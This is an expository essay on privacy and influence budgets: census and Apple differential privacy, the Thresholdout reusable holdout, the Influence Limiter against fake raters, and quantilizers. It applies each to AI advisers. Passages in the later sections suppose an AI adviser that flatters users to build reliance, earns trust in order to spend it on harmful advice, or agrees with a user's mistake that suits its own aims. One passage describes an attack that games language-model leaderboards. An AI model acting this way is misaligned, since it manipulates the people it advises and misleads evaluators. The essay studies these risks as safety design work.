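In June 2021 the US Census Bureau had to choose a total for its redistricting file, the local population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. The Census Bureau (2021) announced ε = 19.61, made up of 17.14 for the file on people and 2.47 for the file on housing units. An internal body, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, made the decision. It had started much lower, as the bureau's notice *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) records:

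| Version | ε, people | ε, housing | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early development | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Test data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 199,000 |
| Final, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 328 million |

A privacy budget of 19.61 guarantees almost no protection in the worst case. It would allow someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that something was true of you to become 99.7% sure of it. Nissim and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, a budget of no more than 1.

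The number rose because the committee was trying to meet accuracy targets. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), it controlled both the total and the split so that particular tables would meet those targets at particular geographic levels. The bureau's algorithm, TopDown, makes noisy counts at each level from the nation down to the census block, and every level and every type of question uses part of the total. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside analysis, compares this to a fiscal budget that an agency allocates until it has spent everything. Most of the increase after April went to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and larger areas. Some went to housing, because users wanted more accurate occupancy rates.

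The complaints the bureau lists from comments on its April data are about accuracy. Users reported errors for tribal areas, and error patterns that differed between large and small places and between more and less diverse ones. Some wanted nearly exact counts for single blocks, which the bureau refused because that would have defeated the protection. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* described ε as a dial, which the bureau had now turned well above the settings that critics had attacked. Whoever set an influence budget for an AI adviser would probably face the same pressure, because users notice a worse answer straight away and few would notice the protection that came with it.

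Ron Jarmin, the bureau's acting director, said the settings struck "the best balance" between usable statistics and the bureau's legal duty of confidentiality. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the bureau, gave a more technical defence in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. They argue that one number can't summarise the protection. The total covers an attacker who uses every table to learn anything at all about a person, but an attacker after one particular fact may face a much tighter limit. They also note that an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on a curve, and compare relying on it alone to studying an elephant from "a single hair on its tail".

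I think they are right about attackers.

They may be, at least about the realistic ones. But by the same argument, respondents could not learn from the published figure how well the bureau was protecting them.

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that the bureau left some statistics out of the 19.61 total as a matter of policy. It published state population totals, for example, exactly as counted, and an exact count has no finite ε. The total also excluded later releases. The same committee chose separate settings for the next big file, on demographic and housing characteristics, which the bureau scheduled for May 2023. That file drew on the same people's answers, so it added to their total privacy loss.

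In 2026 the decision was made at a level above the committee. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported in June that a new order barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy. By August, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials had confirmed at a statistics conference that they would have to withhold entire data sets. They denied any political aim, though outside experts and advocacy groups suspected one. The loss of data follows from the trade-off that Dinur and Nissim found, because a curator who can't add noise to the answers has to give fewer of them.

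### Apple's daily refill

Apple's system adds the noise on the user's own device, as in randomised response, so the company never receives the raw data and each device keeps its own account. Apple announced the system in June 2016 without publishing its ε or its budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by decompiling the code, tracing it as it ran and changing the settings files to see what happened. For the four uses that Apple had first announced, they found these allowances:

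| Type of data | ε per record | Records per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature did not seem to work on the Mac yet, so the real maximum there was 6 a day.

Each type of data had its own balance, which the software topped up every day, and any unused allowance carried over. Tang and colleagues give the example of someone who types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. Ten records go to Apple that day and ten the next, so the loss is 10 on each day instead of the nominal 1. The balance counted records rather than ε, so a new word at ε = 2 used one unit, the same as an emoji at ε = 1.

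Because the budget refills each day, the bound on the total loss is 16 times the number of days since the user opted in. After a year it is 5,840. The sharper formula lowers that to about 4,100, which is still useless as a guarantee. A daily allowance limits how fast the loss grows but not how large it can become. A daily influence allowance for an AI adviser would have the same weakness, because it would catch a sudden push but allow a slow, steady one.

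The actual leak may have been far smaller than these totals. Apple attached no user or device identifiers to the records, which should make it harder to link one person's submissions over time, though Tang and colleagues left open how much that helps. The code also had safeguards, such as a fixed ceiling of 2 on each record's ε. But Apple set the allowances alone and could change them without telling anyone. It doubled the daily allowance for new words between two versions of macOS, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29.

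### Advertising measurement

Advertisers want to know how many of the people who saw an advert later bought the product. Browser makers have tried to measure this without letting companies follow people from site to site. Regehr and colleagues mention measurement systems among the uses of per-person accounting. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards, has been drafting a design in which the browser remembers which adverts it showed. When the user buys something, the shop's site asks the browser for an encrypted report. A separate service adds up many reports and publishes only a noisy total.

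Each browser keeps a privacy budget for each site that requests reports, and every report uses some of it. Once the budget is used up, the browser sends reports containing only zeros, because an open refusal would reveal something about the user: the remaining budget depends on which adverts they saw. As a result, the advertiser's totals are too low, and it can't easily tell by how much. The budget also renews every week, so it has the same problem as Apple's.

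These proposals have struggled commercially. Google said in October 2025 that it would retire the measurement system it had built into Chrome, along with most of its wider Privacy Sandbox programme. As of 2026, the W3C design is still a draft.

Separate budgets for each site protect people only if the sites don't compare results. If ten advertisers each have a budget of 1 and pool their reports, the limit on what they can learn together is 10. The browser handles all their requests, so it could also enforce a joint limit. That would still not cover someone who owns a phone and a laptop, since each device would start with a full budget and have no record of how much the other had used.

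## The reusable holdout: limiting how far a dataset misleads its analyst

So far, the budget has protected the people whose records are in the data. The same accounting can also protect the analyst, because someone who repeatedly queries one dataset can end up believing things that are true only of that dataset.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a researcher who wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of measures of diet. The researcher keeps the foods that correlate with blood pressure in the sample, fits a model to those foods, and runs a standard significance test on the same sample. The test doesn't account for the foods the researcher dropped, so the model can look convincing even if diet has no effect. The statistician David Freedman demonstrated this problem, now called Freedman's paradox, in 1983.

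The usual protection is a *holdout set*. The analyst sets aside part of the data, works freely on the rest (the *training set*), and checks the result against the holdout. This works once, but if the analyst changes the model after seeing its holdout score, the new model depends on the holdout too, and its next score may be too high. The safe remedy is to collect fresh data for every check, which few people can afford.

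### How 500 useless variables look like a discovery

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who makes this mistake. The analyst has 20,000 records, half for training and half for the holdout. Each record has 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1. The labels are random, so no variable predicts them and no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time.

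The analyst keeps a variable only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in the training and holdout halves and is larger than one standard deviation of chance variation in both. The analyst then takes the k remaining variables with the strongest training correlations, adds up their values (flipping the sign of those that correlate negatively), and predicts the label from the sign of the total. With k = 500, this classifier's accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

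The 13 extra points come from many small biases adding up. A useless variable has about a 5% chance of passing the analyst's check, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass by luck. A typical one would predict the holdout labels correctly about 50.6% of the time on its own, an edge too small to notice. When the analyst adds up all 500, their biases sum to about 7.6, while the random spread of the total is only √500, or about 22, so the total has the right sign 63% of the time. The privacy loss from 10,000 noisy counts builds up in the same way.

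### Thresholdout, step by step

The same researchers' remedy is an algorithm called *Thresholdout*, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can only ask Thresholdout for averages, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout has a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and it handles each question as follows.

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout, and takes the gap between them.
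2. It compares the gap with T, after adding Laplace noise to the threshold (scale 2σ) and to the comparison (scale 4σ).
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway. The budget stays the same.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the holdout average with Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces B by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.
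5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 0.04. If a classifier scores 63% in training and 62% on the holdout, the analyst gets back 63% and the budget stays the same. If it scores 70% in training and 50% on the holdout, the analyst gets back something like 50.6% and the budget falls by one. Without noise in the comparison, an analyst could adjust a question slightly until the reply changed, and so work out the exact holdout value.

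Two holdout sets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. Under this definition, Thresholdout satisfies ε-differential privacy with a total ε of 2B/(σn), where n is the number of holdout records. With 10,000 records, σ = 0.01 and a budget B of 10, the total is 0.2 however many questions the analyst asks. Agreements add nothing to the total because changing one record moves every gap by at most 1/n. Raising the noisy threshold by 1/n would therefore preserve every earlier agreement, so one small shift in a single noise draw is enough to cover a thousand agreements in a row.

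In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. The training and holdout averages for a useless variable typically differ by about 0.014, well under the threshold of 0.04, so the analyst usually gets the training average back and learns almost nothing about which variables happened to do well on the holdout. The final accuracy estimates were valid to within the threshold. In a second version, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, enough for a perfect analyst to be right about 61% of the time, and Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

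However, this was a simulation on artificial data, and its settings were looser than the proof requires. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, adds that the simulation used Gaussian noise, which the proof does not cover.

The proof's guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose an analyst wants 1,000 answers, all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of 10. With the published constants, the holdout must contain about 17 million records, while collecting a fresh sample of 530 records for each question would take only 530,000. Thresholdout needs less data for very long series of questions. For a million questions, it needs about 28 million records, compared with 875 million for fresh samples. Later proofs have better constants, but fresh data remains the simpler choice for anyone who can get it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates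 in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites the reusable holdout but requires a fresh audit sample for each change that an agent proposes to make to itself.

### Why a privacy guarantee prevents false findings

If an analyst can reach the holdout only through a differentially private mechanism, the post-processing rule makes any question the analyst derives from its answers a differentially private output too. The question can't depend much on any one record, so the analyst is in nearly the same position as someone who chose it before anyone collected the data. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the whole interaction satisfies ε-differential privacy, the chance that the question's holdout average differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records and ε = 0.05, that is less than one in ten billion.

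Without such a mechanism, an analyst can be badly misled after a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of records. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack already shows this. An analyst who has rebuilt most of the dataset can ask what fraction of people appear in the rebuilt records. The answer is nearly 100% in the sample and may be close to zero in the population. Adding noise to every answer raises the number of safe questions to roughly the square of the number of records, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can do much better for arbitrary questions. Thresholdout can go further because it only has to limit the number of answers that correct the analyst.

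### Max-information

The team also wanted a single measure that would cover differential privacy and other ways of limiting what an analyst learns. They defined the *max-information* between a dataset X and an output Y as the smallest k for which, for every possible dataset x and output y,

Pr[X = x | Y = y] ≤ 2^k × Pr[X = x].

If the max-information is one bit, no output can more than double the probability of any dataset. An approximate version allows exceptions with a small probability β, like δ in differential privacy.

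Suppose a bad outcome, such as the analyst settling on a question whose holdout average is far from the truth, would have probability at most p for any question fixed in advance. If the max-information is k bits, the probability when the question depends on the holdout is at most 2^k × p, plus β in the approximate version. For one fixed question and 10,000 records, the chance that the holdout average is more than 0.05 too high is at most e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so 2^k × p stays small even when k is a few dozen bits.

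Dwork and colleagues prove limits on k for two kinds of mechanism.

**Differential privacy.** If the records are independent draws from one population, an ε-differentially private mechanism has approximate max-information of at most

1.44 × (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)) bits.

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is about 4.6 bits. If the records can depend on each other in any way, the limit is 1.44 × εn, or 144 bits. This weaker limit follows from applying the group bound from the first section to all n records at once.

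**Short outputs.** A mechanism that can produce only N different outputs has approximate max-information of at most log₂(N/β), because each output leads the analyst to one question and so at most N questions could go wrong. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million outputs. Some proposals for AI oracles cap the length of their answers for a similar reason. A short output need not be differentially private, since even one bit could reveal somebody's medical diagnosis, and a differentially private output can be any length.

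The short-output limit also supports counting only disagreements against the budget. A second algorithm, *SparseValidate*, lets the analyst submit any yes-or-no tests of the holdout and stops after a set number of failures. A hundred unrestricted answers could carry 100 bits. If at most three can be failures, only 166,751 sequences are possible, or about 17 bits.

Max-information adds up over adaptive steps. If the first step has approximate max-information k₁ with exception probability β₁, and the second has k₂ with β₂ for every possible output of the first, the two together have at most k₁ + k₂ with β₁ + β₂. An analyst could therefore use the differentially private mechanism above, at 4.6 bits, and then SparseValidate, at 17 bits plus 20 for a β of one in a million, for a total of about 42 bits. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻²² by 2⁴² gives less than one in a billion, so the two-in-a-million exception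 accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

Mutual information, the average counterpart of max-information, would not work here, for much the same reason that KL divergence is a poor measure of privacy. One bit of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 2.5%, whereas one bit of max-information can raise it only to two in a million.

### Where (ε, δ) mechanisms fall short

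The limit for differential privacy above applies only when δ is zero, but the square-root saving of advanced composition needs a positive δ. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) partly closed this gap in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*. They proved a similar bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε), but only when the records are independent draws from one population. They also showed that no such bound can hold for all data.

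The counterexample has two steps, each harmless alone. The dataset is n random bits. The first step publishes a short message that picks out a family of possible datasets, which includes the real one and in which any two members differ in many places. The second step finds the member nearest to the real dataset and publishes it if the distance, plus some noise, is small enough. For any fixed message, the second step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. If changing one record changes which member is nearest, the dataset must be far from every member, and the step publishes one with probability at most δ. Otherwise the change moves the distance by at most 1, which the noise hides. Together, the two steps publish the whole dataset with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million records, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first message needs fewer than 20,000 bits.

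The records are no longer independent once the analyst has seen the first message, so the bound does not apply to the second step. If the (ε, δ) step comes first, the total stays bounded. Anyone who keeps a running total across different methods therefore has to know the order of the steps as well as how much each one adds.

Rogers and colleagues also give a rule for applying the bound. If the analyst chose a hypothesis after learning up to k bits about the data, testing it at a significance level of (α − β)/2^k limits the chance of a false discovery to α. With 4.6 bits, a 5% level drops to about 0.2%.

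### Leaderboards with many criteria

AI benchmarks are the best-known reused holdouts, since developers test model after model on the same questions. The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues reported that overfitting was common in competitions on the website Kaggle, but a later analysis of over a hundred such competitions found little severe overfitting. One explanation, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had already proposed, is that people mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far. Their *Ladder* algorithm publishes a new score only when a model beats the best score so far by a margin.

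Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more models can be the best at something. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

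Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted up to 32,768 random combinations of two real models, saw only restricted feedback, and merged the promising combinations by majority vote. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the merged model falsely ranked first in 48.5% of trials on average. When it published the scores of every model that no earlier one had beaten across the board, the rate was 95.2%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the two rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. None of the merged models ranked first on unused questions. They leave open how often ordinary developers cause this problem unintentionally.

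### From data to advice

Thresholdout uses up its budget only on answers that depart from what the analyst already had, and an adviser's budget could work the same way. If someone plans to save 8% of their salary and asks an assistant to check the plan, agreeing would use none of the budget and recommending 12% would use some. This would allow far more answers than if every answer used some of the budget, as long as departures are rare. Allouah and Duchi's result is a reason for caution about that condition, because people ask an assistant about many subjects and it can depart from their views in many ways.

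Thresholdout deducts as much from the budget for an accurate correction as for a misleading one, so under the rule the people who are wrong most often, and need the most help, would use up their budgets first. The rule also requires people to have an answer before they ask, and many people ask for advice because they don't have one.

Thresholdout can safely return the training average without using any of the budget, because it does so only when that average is close to the holdout average. Under the same rule, an adviser with an aim of its own could agree with a mistake that suited it and use none of its budget.

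Two other features of the holdout setting are hard to reproduce with an AI adviser. Every question to a holdout has a true answer, the average over the whole population, and anyone can check a reply by collecting fresh data. Whether to leave a job or end a marriage has no such average. The numbers are also much less favourable for an adviser. The analyst can receive 42 bits because the bad outcome starts with a probability of 2 × 10⁻²². If one person in a hundred would make some bad decision anyway, a seven-bit limit would allow that decision to become certain.

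Finally, the analyst trusts Thresholdout, which sees both datasets, follows published rules and has no stake in the result. The errors in the holdout are also random rather than chosen to push the analyst in some direction. If an AI adviser compared its own answers with the asker's and decided which ones counted against its influence budget, it would be enforcing its own limit.

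## The Influence Limiter: a damage budget for people who rate items

A recommender system suggests films or products based on other people's ratings. Unlike Thresholdout, it can separate helpful advice from misleading advice, because the user eventually watches the film and says whether it was good. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) used this feedback to design a budget that shrinks only when a rating is harmful.

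The Influence Limiter is a defense against attackers who open many accounts to raise one product's ratings or lower a rival's. Researchers call these fake accounts *sybils* or *shills*, and by 2007 people were already paying for votes on the news site Digg. The Influence Limiter limits the damage that any account can do to the predictions shown to one person, the *target*, without trying to identify the fakes. It allows an account more influence once its ratings have helped that person.

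### The algorithm

The designers choose n, the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c, the total damage they will accept from all of them. Each rater has a balance that starts at c/n. The system predicts how likely the target is to like each film. The error of a prediction is its squared distance from the target's verdict (1 for liked, 0 for disliked), so a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.25 either way. When a rating comes in, the system does the following.

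1. It notes the current prediction, say 50%.
2. It works out what the prediction would be if it took the rating at full strength, say 90%.
3. It moves the prediction only part of the way there. The fraction it moves, w, is the rater's balance, or 1 if the balance is larger than 1.
4. Once the target has rated the film, it updates the rater's balance:

new balance = old balance + w × (error of the current prediction − error at full strength).

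Suppose n is 100 and c is 1, so each balance starts at 0.01. One rater likes five films in turn. For each film, the prediction starts at 50% and would rise to 90% if the rating counted at full strength. If the target likes the film, the error at full strength is 0.01, and the balance grows by 24%. If the target dislikes it, the error is 0.81, and the balance shrinks by 56%.

| Film | Balance before | Prediction shown | Target's verdict | Balance after |
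|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 50.4% | liked | 0.0124 |
| 2 | 0.0124 | 50.5% | liked | 0.0154 |
| 3 | 0.0154 | 50.6% | liked | 0.0191 |
| 4 | 0.0191 | 50.8% | disliked | 0.0084 |
| 5 | 0.0084 | 50.3% | liked | 0.0104 |

One miss cancels almost four hits. A rater with no misses would reach a balance of 1, and so full influence, after 22 films.

An attacker can also rate ten films accurately on purpose, which raises the balance to 0.086, and then recommend a terrible one as strongly as possible. The prediction for that film goes from 50% to 54.3%, which adds 0.045 to its error. But the ten accurate ratings had removed about 0.124 of error, so the target is still better off overall.

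### What it guarantees

No rater's balance can fall below zero, because one film can change the error by at most 1 and the system multiplies that change by a fraction no larger than the balance. The balance also understates how much good a rater has done. Squared error rises faster the further a prediction is from the truth, so moving 1% of the way towards a good prediction removes more than 1% of the error that moving all the way would remove, and moving 1% of the way towards a bad one adds less than 1% of the error that moving all the way would add. So a rater's total harm, minus all the help they have given, is never more than their starting balance of c/n.

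The total damage from n fake accounts is at most c, however many films they rate and however well they coordinate. In the example, a hundred fake accounts could together do no more damage than turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. In their short 2008 account, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust and add that raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly.

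The limit applies to the sum of *immediate* damage over all films, where immediate damage is the change in the prediction for the film being rated. A rater who has built up a large balance can therefore still ruin a single prediction.

### What it costs honest raters

A new honest rater starts with the same tiny balance as a fake, so at first the system wastes most of what they know. In the 2007 paper's appendix, Resnick and Sami prove that the logarithm of an honest rater's balance grows, on average, by at least half the squared distance between the current prediction and the rater's own. For someone who moves predictions from 50% to 90% and is right nine times in ten, that guarantees an average gain of at least 0.08 per film, and the exact average is 0.11. Getting from a balance of 0.01 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 100, or 4.6, which takes about 41 films.

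In general, the information lost from each honest rater is of order log(n/c). Protection against a million fakes instead of a hundred would require each rater to rate three times as many films, about 124. That is a small increase for ten thousand times as many fakes, although many people never rate 124 films.

Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose a system gives full influence to anyone who has been right k times in a row. Out of n fake accounts, about n/2^k will have such a record by luck. With a million fakes, that is about 977 after 10 films and one after 20. If each lucky account can do a fixed amount of harm on its next rating, the system has to wait until n/2^k falls to about c, so k must be about log₂(n/c). Until then, an honest expert's record looks the same as a lucky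 guesser's, and the system has to limit both.

The waiting time grows without limit as n does. A system safe against unlimited fakes would therefore have to ignore everything its honest raters know.

### Fake identities more generally

Other kinds of reputation system have similar problems. Jonathan Traupman cites a proof that any system is theoretically vulnerable to fake accounts if it would calculate the same reputations after the accounts swapped names. Designers can make accounts harder to open, for instance by requiring a credit card, but this drives users away and reduces privacy.

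*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues) limits the number of fake votes on each item instead of the total number of fake accounts. New accounts start with no trust. When the target tries an item and likes it, the system divides a fixed amount of trust among the unproven accounts that voted for it, so opening more accounts only makes each share smaller. The number of bad recommendations grows with the logarithm of the number of fake votes per item. In a test on a year of Digg data, with 10 billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest votes on each item, about 12% of recommendations were bad.

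A trial period doesn't work, because a fake account can vote for ten good items to pass the trial and then cheat. Rewarding early raters has a similar flaw, since attackers can rush to vote first for a story that is sure to be popular and collect credit for a prediction that later raters would have made anyway. The Influence Limiter is vulnerable to this because it compares each rating only with the prediction just before it. Its guarantee still holds as stated, but some of the "help" that offsets later harm may be worth nothing to the target. DSybil gives no credit for an item that trusted accounts already support strongly enough, but this lets attackers crowd in and stop honest accounts from earning trust.

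Both systems need the target to get feedback on the same source many times. Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) drops that requirement but gives weaker limits on the damage from each fake. Christiano also proved that, over k interactions per user, the honest users must together lose an amount of order √k for each dishonest user to find out who is dishonest.

### How it differs from an epsilon budget

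An epsilon budget counts good changes as well as harmful ones. Under the Influence Limiter, a source can have an enormous effect without using any of its budget if the effect is good.

A rater's allowance has no fixed ceiling, unlike the limit in a privacy filter. It grows only when the rater has improved the target's predictions, whereas Apple's privacy budget refills every day. Someone therefore has to find out later whether those predictions were right, which an epsilon budget doesn't require.

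The Influence Limiter simply adds the fakes' allowances together, n times c/n. It has no square-root saving, and shouldn't, because one attacker can make all the fakes push in the same direction, whereas privacy losses partly cancel because the noise is random.

A result about a different kind of recommender is closer to epsilon. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied algorithms whose predictions are a weighted average of what they would learn from honest data and what they would learn from manipulated data. If a fraction r of the data is manipulated, the algorithm gives any series of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest data alone would give it. The log-likelihood ratio in that direction is therefore never more than

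ln(1/(1 − r)),

however many items are in the series. With 10% manipulated data, this total is 0.105, about the ε that the insurer spent on a single count.

Since the total distortion is fixed, the average per item shrinks as the target rates more items. In an example from Yan and Van Roy, a system that would be right 80% of the time without manipulation stays right at least 75% of the time if each new user rates 21 products before receiving any recommendations. As with the Influence Limiter, no single product has a guarantee, because an attacker could concentrate the whole distortion of 0.105 on one item.

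### Questions whose outcome nobody sees

The Influence Limiter can't update a balance until the target gives a verdict, and people often never find out whether advice was good. Someone who leaves a job on an assistant's recommendation doesn't learn how staying would have gone. Recommender systems have a mild version of this problem. A rater who pushes the prediction for a good film down to 5% may never lose any balance for it, because the target never watches the film. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as a subject for future work.

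*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on scoring advice, explains that if a person always follows the advice and sees only the result of the action they took, the advice determines which evidence exists, and the usual scoring rules no longer reward honesty. Earlier work that it cites shows that strict honesty incentives require the person to choose at random now and then, with some chance of taking every possible action. Random choice would be fine for films, but few people would accept it for surgery.

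People can't be relied on to do the scoring themselves either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

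### An adviser that earns trust in order to spend it

The Influence Limiter allows a source to build up a balance and then use it to do harm, as the attacker with ten good ratings did. Economists have long studied this strategy. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser whose motives are uncertain, and describes when the adviser benefits from establishing a record of reliability and then exploiting it.

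This is tolerable with films because every film counts the same and the target has already had at least as much help as harm, apart from the c/n. An assistant could give a thousand good recipes and then one ruinous piece of pension advice. If each answer counted equally, the recipes would offset the pension advice many times over.

Measuring harm and help in money or some other common unit would correct this, because a balance earned on recipes could then cover only a few pounds' worth of damage to a pension. But the assistant would also have almost no influence on the pension, even if its advice was excellent. The honest rater needed about 41 verdicts to earn full influence, and most people make only a few pension decisions in their lives. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) similarly found that, in a model of repeated advice, the stakes increase over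 time when the potential conflict of interest is large.

Checking an adviser on questions with known answers may not help much with the large questions. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses an AI that must match established data but may have aims of its own, and concludes that this requirement isn't enough to prevent harmful recommendations about whom to treat.

An AI adviser can also gain influence for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a person follows the advice some fraction of the time, and engaging or flattering messages raise that fraction. An adviser rewarded for approval in each round benefits from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Checking a limit on influence only once,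 at deployment, would not detect this buildup. A cap imposed from outside limits how much control the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

The Influence Limiter avoids Oberman's problem because the recommender sits between the rater and the target and can turn a 90% prediction into a 50.4% one. When a person reads an assistant's answer directly, there is no intermediary to make that adjustment.

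### Harm that works through later decisions

The guarantee covers only immediate damage. Resnick and Sami left open what happens when a rating later distorts predictions about other films, and they thought the danger was greater in recommender systems than in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Many recommenders use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can work out in advance what a rating will do to later predictions.

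*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov, Sami and colleagues, 2010) later examined the same issue in prediction markets, where traders may bet against what they know to mislead later traders and profit from their mistakes. Whether they gain by doing so depends on how their information is related. Honest betting is the only equilibrium if each trader has bought one item from the same batch and knows whether it broke, but it is not an equilibrium if each trader knows one of the votes that will decide an election. Shrinking the rewards for later trades reduces the gains from bluffing, and the market price then converges on what the traders would conclude if they pooled their information.

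It is harder to see what would do the same for an adviser. Suppose an assistant persuades someone early on that their business partner is dishonest, and nobody ever checks. Every later answer about contracts and money might be sensible for a person with a dishonest partner, and would score well when compared with what the person believed just before asking. If the assistant eventually admitted that the partner was honest, the system would credit it with a large improvement.

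## Quantilizers and low-bandwidth oracles: limiting how selective an AI's answers can be

The Influence Limiter works only if somebody later finds out whether the advice was good, but a *quantilizer* doesn't need that feedback. It limits how much more often an AI may give any particular answer than a trusted adviser would, so an answer the adviser almost never gives stays fairly rare, even if nobody can tell that it is harmful.

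Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She wanted an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action, because they go wrong when the score leaves something out. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

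### Sampling from the best fraction

A quantilizer needs a baseline, a score and a fraction q. The baseline assigns a probability to each possible action, and somebody must have reason to think that choosing actions at random with these probabilities is reasonably safe. For advice, the baseline could be the answers that a *baseline adviser*, such as a competent human professional, would give. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline's probability, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, only the part above the cut-off counts.) Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer with q = 1 copies the baseline, and that as q approaches zero, it approaches always picking the best-scoring action the baseline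 might take.

Suppose someone asks what to do with £50,000 of savings, and the AI scores each answer by its promised return. The table ranks the answers by that score.

| Answer | Baseline adviser | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Always the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheme that turns out to be a fraud | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Shares in one company | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0 |
| An index fund | 40% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
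| Pay off the mortgage | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it in cash | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write D(a) for the baseline's probability of action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The actions in the best fraction have a total baseline probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Every action below the cut-off has probability zero, and one that straddles it gets less than its full share. So for every action

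Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a),

so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. In the example, the fraud would cost the whole £50,000, so the baseline adviser's expected loss from it is £500. The expected loss is £1,000 at q = 0.5, £5,000 at q = 0.1, and £50,000 for a system that always picks the top score. The designers don't need to have thought of fraud, because the proof works for any kind of harm.

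Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. Suppose the designers know only that the baseline's expected harm is at most k. For any strategy S, let t be the largest factor by which S raises the probability of an action. If all the harm comes from that action, S's expected harm can be as high as t × k, so t determines the worst case. The best way to keep t at 1/q is the quantilizer's, which gives the top-scoring actions as much extra probability as the limit allows until no probability is left to assign.

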